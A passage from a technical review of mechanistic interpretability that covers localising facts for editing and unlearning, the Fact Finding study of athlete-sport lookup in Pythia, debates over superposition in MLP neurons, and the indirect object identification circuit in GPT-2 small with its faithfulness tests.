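The layers were less uniform. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peaked at layers 2–4, and concrete instances of the same rule at layers 13–15. The components that matter most also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, while attention matters more in Qwen-based models.

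Even within one model, tracing does not identify one stable layer for editing a fact, because the result can change with the wording and with further training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 with one sentence, layer 12 with a second and layer 20 with a third. In *Moir* (2026), a study of knowledge editing, the peak in Qwen3 shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

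Editing methods still use tracing, usually averaged over many facts and applied to a block of layers, as *Moir* does. How well this works depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked words rather than writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well in later layers even though tracing scores dropped. The study therefore chose its editing site by testing edits directly. In Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2, *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found that tracing at the subject's last token pointed to the bottom layers, but edits there damaged the models' general abilities, so the method edits middle layers instead.

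### Removing facts

Unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, is a harder test of localisation than editing because it is supposed to leave nothing for a later user to recover, while an edit only has to outweigh the old fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing which components to retrain in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One method was causal tracing, and another was to find the MLP layers that look up the fact. For athletes and their sports, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy in reading the sport from the athlete's vector rose fastest.

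Retraining the components chosen by tracing often worked no better than retraining the whole model, and sometimes it worked worse. Retraining the lookup layers gave more durable results. The old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions, and they returned more slowly, if at all, when the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that tracing measures only effects on the output, so it tends to pick out the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Changing those components can leave the fact in the subject's vector, where the model may still retrieve it when the question is asked in another form.

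For this reason, some later work combines several tests. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies how to remove knowledge of particular people from models that handle both images and text. It selects MLP layers by tracing and by transplanting weights between models, and reports that the choice of layers matters for removing one identity without harming others.

None of these studies could check its chosen weights against the true storage site, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which the site is known. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, restricting the updates for each group of people to a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested whether existing unlearning methods changed the right weights, using a score on which 0.5 is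 chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost completely in the model's answers. A simple method that was given the correct weights to change scored 0.915.

Correct localisation also made the removal of email addresses last longer. After further training on other people's details, the models treated with existing methods leaked more of the supposedly forgotten addresses than the model treated with the informed method. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted this leakage as well as the informed one. Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing, and the one ROME-derived method they tested used early-to-middle layers chosen in earlier work. Tracing would have had little chance of isolating the storage weights anyway, because the researchers had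 scattered them at random across almost all layers, and no selection of whole layers could have picked them out.

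## Reading the fact lookup neuron by neuron

Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers add facts about a subject at the last token of its name, but did not explain how the neurons do this. In the Fact Finding project (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain it for one kind of fact, the sport that an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers at a single token, but could not work out what the neurons in those layers were doing.

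### Isolating the lookup

They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, because it was the smallest that did the task well. Each prompt began with an example about golf and ended with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The 1,500 athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave the right sport a probability above 50% for each.

Athletes make a good test because one part of a name is rarely enough to identify the sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that doesn't imply that someone called Michael Duncan does, so the model has to respond to the combination of tokens in the name.

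The researchers worked backwards from the answer. For each clean prompt, the corrupted prompt named an athlete from another sport. At the last token of the prompt, they patched one component at a time, so that the change could reach the output directly but not through any later component. A few attention heads accounted for most of the effect. These heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport had to be available there already. The most important head, in layer 16, also passed the sport to several of the others.

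Next, the researchers replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and checked how often the answer was still right. They number layers from 0.

| Version of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Full model (on athletes chosen because it knows them) | 100% |
| Everything from layer 16 onward replaced by a linear readout, built from the weights of the main head | 98% |
| The same readout applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
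| As above, without the text before the name and without attention from layer 2 onward | 85% |

The model therefore looks up the sport whenever the name appears, even if nothing in the prompt mentions sport. For two-token names, the researchers could also reduce the first two layers to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. This left a stack of five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6, that took the sum as input and produced a vector from which the readout could get the sport. This small network was right 86% of the time.

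### Why the neurons might share facts

The five layers have about 50,000 neurons in total, and the team guessed that Pythia knows more facts than that, too many for each to have its own neuron. They therefore expected the model to use superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "plays basketball", that the network represents as a direction in its vectors.

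Superposition is possible because of the geometry of large vectors. Pythia's vectors have 2,560 numbers, so at most 2,560 directions can be at right angles to each other, but vastly more can be almost at right angles. A network can assign a feature to each of these directions, though the features then interfere, since adding one slightly changes the reading of others. The interference is small when few features are active at once. Facts about people meet this condition because the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token.

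If the neurons work this way, each one contributes to many facts and each fact depends on many neurons. Researchers had already noticed that single neurons often fire on unrelated inputs, which they call polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible explanation for it.

### A lookup in one step

The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect combinations of tokens. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtracts 1 from the total, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Pythia's neurons use a smoother function but could do nearly the same.

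To use fewer neurons, the model would need each one to respond to several athletes. One neuron might respond to "Michael or Tim" followed by "Jordan or Duncan". It would fire correctly for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, but wrongly for Tim Jordan. Since each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, the correct facts would add up and the errors would mostly cancel.

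Google DeepMind's researchers derived three predictions from this hypothesis, and all three failed.

If every neuron reads the name directly, the five layers should not depend on each other. For every pair of layers, the researchers replaced what one MLP layer passes to the other with its average value. Performance dropped substantially, especially when they cut the connections from layer 2. This is the weakest of the three results, because layer 2 might make the same change to every name, and later layers might only depend on that change having been made.

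The researchers found nine facts that Pythia knows about Michael Jordan, ablated the neurons one at a time, and compared the effects on each pair of facts. The correlations were very low, even though recognising "Michael Jordan" is the same task for every fact and so should depend on the same neurons. The one moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the professional draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

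Finally, the neurons that feed the sport-reading head should themselves detect the combination of names. To test this, the team compared average activations on four groups of names:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other first names with Jordan) − (Michael with other surnames) + (neither name)

A neuron that detects the combination scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that only adds up the two names scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In the median case, the neurons feeding the head produced only about 23% of the total excess themselves, so earlier neurons had done most of the combining. The team does not rely heavily on the exact figure, because the experiment is complicated and involved many subjective choices.

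The search did find one neuron with an understandable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 responds to baseball players. It activates more strongly for a baseball player than for an athlete who plays another sport about 89% of the time. Ablating it raised the model's prediction error (loss) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fired on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links" and on part of the word "goalkeeping", so even this neuron probably does more than recognise baseball.

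### Scrambling the name first

Under the other hypothesis, early layers would scramble the name into a vector unlike that of any other name, and later layers would look up that vector. Programmers call the scrambling step hashing.

Hashing would solve a problem that arises when a neuron's input is just a first-name part plus a surname part. No setting of the weights lets such a neuron fire for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also firing for at least one of the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The real pair and the swapped pair contain the same name parts, so the neuron's inputs add up to the same total for each pair. Suppose the neuron fires when its input is above 1. If the inputs for both real names are above 1, their total is above 2, so the input for at least one swapped name must also be above 1.

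The evidence for hashing was mixed. Probes identified the sport about half the time from the summed name vectors, compared with a third for guessing, and their accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the layers, with the largest step between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling would erase any trace of the sport in the early layers, so probes there should do no better than guessing. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for invented names, whereas pure scrambling should produce outputs of similar size for both.

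The layers do break up sums, which supports the hypothesis. The researchers compared a layer's average output for two real players with its average after they swapped the surnames. On a scale where 0 means the sum is intact and 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the real ones than arbitrary names are, most of the five layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. With randomly shuffled weights, the layers scored 0.2 to 0.4, so the trained weights break up sums more than chance would.

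A weaker version of the hypothesis may still be true, in which early layers mostly scramble but also begin to identify the sport. The team found this extremely hard to test. In one experiment, they removed from each athlete's vector the part that could be built from the other athletes' vectors, and the baseball neuron still did somewhat better than chance. This seemed to show that the neuron looks up individual players. They later realised that the vectors are noisy enough for some shared "plays baseball" signal to survive the removal, so the result could also be explained by the neuron detecting that signal.

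### What the failure left behind

The team concluded that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, and stopped after six or seven person-months. In his reading list, Nanda describes how the model stores facts as "cursed and complex". The researchers suspect that the lookup may have little interpretable structure to find. A network that carries out a procedure, such as addition, has intermediate results that a researcher can look for. But knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict George Brett's, so the network has to memorise each one, and nothing in training favours a readable arrangement. Small networks that the team trained to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers were just as hard to interpret. The suspicion remains unproven, and 1,500 athletes may be too few to reveal the structure of 50,000 neurons.

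Patching and ablation had nevertheless made a vague question about a 32-layer model precise. The researchers knew what went into the five layers and what came out, so they could state exact hypotheses and refute them. They also had a usable description of the whole, which broadly matched the account by Geva and colleagues. The team recommends treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying what the rest of the model does with the results. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long pursued full reverse-engineering, has since also made it a lower priority than work with nearer-term uses in safety, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

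### How a model joins the pieces of a word

Researchers have made more progress on a similar task in which they know what the finished vector should look like. Llama 2 7B normally receives "poor" as one token, but if an experimenter feeds it "po" and "or" instead, the model must assemble the word, much as Pythia assembles a name. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) measures success near the end of the network by comparing the vector at the last piece with the one the model computes for the intact word. A perfect match scores 1. "Po" and "or" score 0.91, while "err" and "or" score only 0.48. Among the best-matching fifth of split words, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the worst fifth.

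Each of their contrastive pairs matches a successful run with a failed run that shares one of its two pieces. They patched activations at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one. If the patch worked completely, the run on "err" and "or" would end up with the vector for "poor".

| Successful and failed word | What differs | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by layer 1 MLP |
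|---|---|---|---|
| po + or, err + or | First piece | 53% | At most 28% |
| fo + lder, fo + od | Second piece | 1% | 53% |

Attention carries information about the first piece to the second, and the MLP layer then combines that information with the second piece. Patching the attention output therefore has almost no effect when the first piece is the same in both runs. Three attention heads account for most of the attention effect. In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which have no word to assemble, patching the same attention output closed only about 6% of the gap.

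The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, though they took one to five layers in some and five to ten in others, depending on how the model encodes word order. Knowing the location also made it possible to predict whether a model would assemble a word correctly. A linear probe on early-layer activations ranked a success above a failure 94% to 97% of the time.

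It is less clear how the MLP layer combines the pieces. When the researchers scaled the layer's output up from zero, the match with the intact word improved smoothly until the output reached its normal size. They took this as evidence that the layer does not look up discrete entries. But they were scaling a vector that the layer had already computed, and a vector from a lookup table could produce the same smooth curve. The study also covers only words that have their own token, which excludes most people's names.

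### Reading what each neuron adds

For years, attempts to interpret single neurons in language models gave poor results. In 2023, an OpenAI project rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Several studies from late 2026 report that neurons are much more interpretable than this suggests, partly because the studies address a different question.

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Most earlier studies asked what text makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what the neuron contributes to the output. They read the added vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language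 Models*. Researchers build the lens by nudging the residual stream at one layer and averaging the response at the final layer over many texts. Multiplying this average response by the model's output weights gives the tokens that any added vector promotes (Elie, *J-space, open models*).

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", which is the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the Gospel's author. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone. An automatically generated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, did not mention "John".

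Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to test facts, and usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which agrees with Fact Finding. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but readable.

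This is more than Fact Finding could explain about most of Pythia's neurons, but knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not explain how it recognises both the program and the Gospel. Recognising a combination of tokens is the step that the Google DeepMind team could not explain. The example also comes from near the end of a 32-layer model, where vectors are close to being converted into words, whereas Pythia looks up the sport in layers 2 to 6.

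Readable outputs can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models after unlearning, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### The case against superposition

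Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, arguing that researchers were wrong to explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in networks being readable. Cammarata's view is that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

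Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, estimated that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, tested a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. The researchers report three main results:

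- Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- From a short written description of a neuron, another model could judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.

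These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds plausible, but they don't show that anyone can read a fact lookup. Distinguishing text that strongly activates a neuron from random text is fairly easy, and the descriptions work best for strong activations. Average loss is also insensitive to factual knowledge. Any one athlete's sport matters in very little text, so a model could lose many such facts with little change in the average. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

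*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, a neuron could have a single clear function and still be hard to explain, because its input is a vector in which many features overlap.

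*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, is the most direct reply to Goodfire. It repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire, and measured the share of neurons each model needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Goodfire found in its one model. The number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, so explaining a single prediction means reading far more neurons in the larger model.

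## Indirect object identification: from locations to a full circuit

Researchers struggled to explain how neurons in Pythia look up facts. They have had more success with a task that mainly requires moving information between words, because attention heads do this and a small model has far fewer heads than neurons. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification.

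In Nanda's grid for sentences of this type, information about the second name moves to the last token at around layers 7 and 8. The grid does not show whether the model moves the name itself or only the fact that it is a repeat. Wang and colleagues tried to find every attention head involved and determine what each one does.

They generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the contrasting prompts, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". This sentence has the same grammar and still needs a name next, but patching from it removes the information about both which name is repeated and what the names are. This is a broader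 contrast than Nanda's, which changed the second "John" to "Mary".

The researchers also used the unrelated-names sentences for ablation. To switch off a head, they replaced its output with its average over such sentences from the same template. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name and the average would still carry the information that there is a repeat.

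### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head in the ordinary way, the change reaches everything downstream. If the logit difference falls, the head may have written the answer itself, or it may only have passed information to another head that did. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to distinguish these cases. It lets the change reach only one chosen component, the receiver.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its unrelated-names counterpart, and save the activations from both.
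2. Run the original sentence again. Give the head under test its output from the unrelated-names sentence, and hold every other attention head at its original output. Let the MLP layers compute as usual.
3. Record the activation that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original sentence a final time, overwriting only the receiver with the recorded activation. Let everything after it compute as usual.
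5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, so the change can't reach the receiver through them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the experiment measures the head's direct effect on the output. If the receiver is another head, it measures the first head's effect through the second. Suppose head A only sends a signal to head B, and B writes the answer. Ordinary patching shows a large effect for both heads, while path patching shows no direct effect of A on the output and a large effect through B.

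The receiver can also be one part of an attention head. A head computes a query at the token where it writes and a key at each token it could read from. It attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query, and copies information, called values, from them. Researchers can patch the path into a head's query to test what determines where it attends, or the path into its values to test what it copies.

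### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching three of these, in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), sharply lowered the logit difference. At the last token, these three heads, which the researchers called name movers, place an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the vectors of various names from early in the network, multiplied them by each head's weights, and converted the results into token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

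Two heads in layers 10 and 11, called negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to. The researchers speculate that these heads help the model hedge its predictions, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of their queries. Path patching into those queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which also work at the last token but attend mainly to the second "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. These heads carry information from the second name to the last token in the same two layers where the shift appears in Nanda's grid, which explains the shift.

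Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with their outputs on altered sentences to find out what information the heads carry. Some of these sentences changed the repeated name, some swapped the places of the first "John" and "Mary", and some did both. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Repeated name in the patched output | Position of its first mention correct | Position reversed |
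|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped with the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum of two effects fits these numbers well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is +1 when its information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the name is unrelated. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The model therefore uses both kinds of information, but depends more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it is.

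The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so other heads must bring its position to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified two groups that do this. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to "and", the token after the first "John". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns by raising the score of B after "A B … A". To find the right "and", they depend on previous token heads in earlier layers, which add information about the preceding token to each token's vector.

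In this task, the output of the induction heads points to the first "John" rather than predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching both groups of heads with outputs from sentences where the positions differed. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the name but kept its position, the reduction was less than 8% as large.

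### Backup heads and self-repair

There were several heads of each type, so the researchers checked for others by ablating all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in layers 9 to 11, which had contributed little before, were now raising the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like the ordinary name movers. The other four are more varied, and one of these attends mostly to the first "John" and promotes that name. After the ablation, the negative name movers also lowered the right answer's score by less.

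Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts about facts. They patched the output of one layer with values from other prompts and recorded how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's original answer. When they disabled attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it by less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

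This makes an important component look unimportant. If a head adds 1 logit to the right answer and later layers restore 0.7 after its removal, the researcher measures a loss of only 0.3. A less useful head that adds 0.5 and has no backup will look more important. In GPT-2 small, a search that only ablated heads and ranked them by the damage could have missed the three heads that write the answer. Path patching to the output avoids this problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate.

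The cause of self-repair remains unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

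Some of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the final vector to a standard size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink that vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other heads' contributions to the right answer. This is why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer.

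Self-repair also raises the question of what belongs in a circuit. The backup heads contribute little when the model is intact, so an account of how it normally finds "Mary" could leave them out. Wang and colleagues included them because they wanted their circuit to predict what happens after damage, when the backup heads matter.

### Testing the circuit

The completed circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head matters only at certain token positions, and the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

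| Group | Heads | Layers | Works at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | Token after the first "John" | Records that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | Second "John" | Finds the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Second "John" | Finds the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | Last token | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
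| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Last token | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Last token | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | Last token | Mostly takes over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, starting with faithfulness. They ablated every head outside the circuit but left the MLP layers in place. The logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

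More than one circuit can have a high faithfulness score. The researchers also tried a naive circuit with about half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's. Leaving out the negative name movers inflates a circuit's performance on the task, which can offset the performance lost by leaving out heads that help.

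The second test, completeness, exposes missing backups. The researchers removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared their performance. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should perform similarly whichever heads are removed. When the researchers removed the name movers, the naive circuit performed much worse than the full model, because the model still had its backups. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, choosing one head at a time, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from different groups in ways the researchers could not explain. The 26-head circuit did no better than the naive one on this part of the test.

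The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no useless parts. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head itself would then change the logit difference. With the other three induction heads gone, removing the fourth lowered the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97 in one case. For two of the backup heads, the largest drop they found was from 0.45 to 0.41. All 26 heads passed the low threshold of 1% of the original logit difference.

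### Causal scrubbing

These tests check which heads the behaviour depends on, but not whether the circuit correctly describes what each head carries, and that description is what makes it an explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test of both. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram that specifies what each component computes and which inputs it needs. If the explanation is correct, swapping activations in any way the diagram implies is harmless should leave the model's performance unchanged. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as possible in a single run, working back from the output to the input.

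Part of an explanation of the name task might be that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the first "John". To test this, causal scrubbing would replace their output with what they produce on a random sentence whose repeated name first appears in the same place. The experiment with unrelated names was effectively this test, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the explanation would be incomplete. Causal scrubbing applies the same test to every component at once, including those the explanation treats as irrelevant.

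Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets balances. An explanation with two claims scored 88%, on a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is the result of shuffling the right answers. Adding a third claim reduced the score to 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps and can be wrong in more ways. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads recovered only 35% of performance. Several refinements, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

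Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the name circuit and *Causal Scrubbing*, later described the method's results on the name task as mediocre and said the low scores were part of why the team stopped working on interpretability. The method has not been widely adopted, partly because it is awkward to implement, and Nanda's reading list suggests that researchers can mostly do without it. It also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate an explanation that, like the naive circuit, leaves out components that work against the answer.

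### How the ablation affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test on the same 26-head circuit and varied how they ablated the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had described connections between particular heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, which matches that description better. The median score was then well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does.

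The score fell when they replaced activations with values from a single unrelated-names sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at all tokens instead of only the circuit's chosen ones. It also depended on how many sentences went into the average and which of the two names came first. The score varied widely between sentences, so the circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on many examples.

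Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how one of these choices affects the score. With a slightly different formula for faithfulness, the circuit scored 0.956 when they replaced the activations outside it with averages, and 0.644 when they took the replacements from a single contrasting sentence.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the components that compute it. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Neither test is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with the ablation used.

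### Different prompts and wrong answers

If the model works by detecting a repeated name and avoiding it, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers had therefore used the circuit to predict a weakness, although they accept that someone could have found such simple examples without it.

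In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences that mention Mary two or three times. The model still usually chooses "Mary", which a rule of removing every repeated name can't explain.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
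| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The ablation itself singles out the correct name, which makes the circuit appear to do better than the model. In the original sentences only "John" appears twice, so the circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". The test ablates those heads at every other token, which removes any information that "Mary" repeats. The S-inhibition heads then have only "John" to suppress. In the intact model, one S-inhibition head splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

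Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer sentences and found all the heads of the original circuit again. The new and original circuits had 92% of their connections in common when the sentence mentioned Mary twice, and 85% when it mentioned her three times. The extra connections came from the added tokens. So the components generalize to new prompts better than the simple three-step rule of finding the names, removing the repeated one and copying what is left.

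*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tests whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model, which an average logit difference hides. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right name. Wrong answers are often close calls that a small disturbance could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues also compared them with right answers that were equally close, and a gap in agreement remained.

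They then restored some of the heads that the circuit leaves out, at particular tokens. Adding 63 head-token pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a fresh set of sentences, and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. In one example, the omitted heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The original circuit therefore accounts well for GPT-2 small's successes on this task but poorly for its errors, which limits its use for diagnosing the model's mistakes.

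*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced indirect object identification through features, which are directions that a separately trained network picks out in the activations. The results largely agree with the account based on attention heads, but the study also found subtle differences in how the model handles sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", which earlier work had treated as the same case.

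### What the full circuit added

Patching the residual stream had already shown where the information was and roughly when it moved. The circuit analysis identified the heads that move it and showed that they carry a position as well as a name. It also found backup heads and heads that make the right answer less likely, which a grid of layers and tokens doesn't show. Researchers have since used the circuit as a reference case for testing other methods, including patches of single directions and automated circuit searches. Zhang and Nanda, for example, judged their corrupted prompts by whether patching found the three name movers. Miller and colleagues warn, however, that comparing an automated search with a known circuit can mislead if the two use different ablations.

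The explanation still has large gaps. Wang and colleagues do not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or exactly how the model encodes the position. Their circuit also covers only the attention heads, which depend on MLP layers that nobody has explained. Ablating most of the MLP layers one at a time did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

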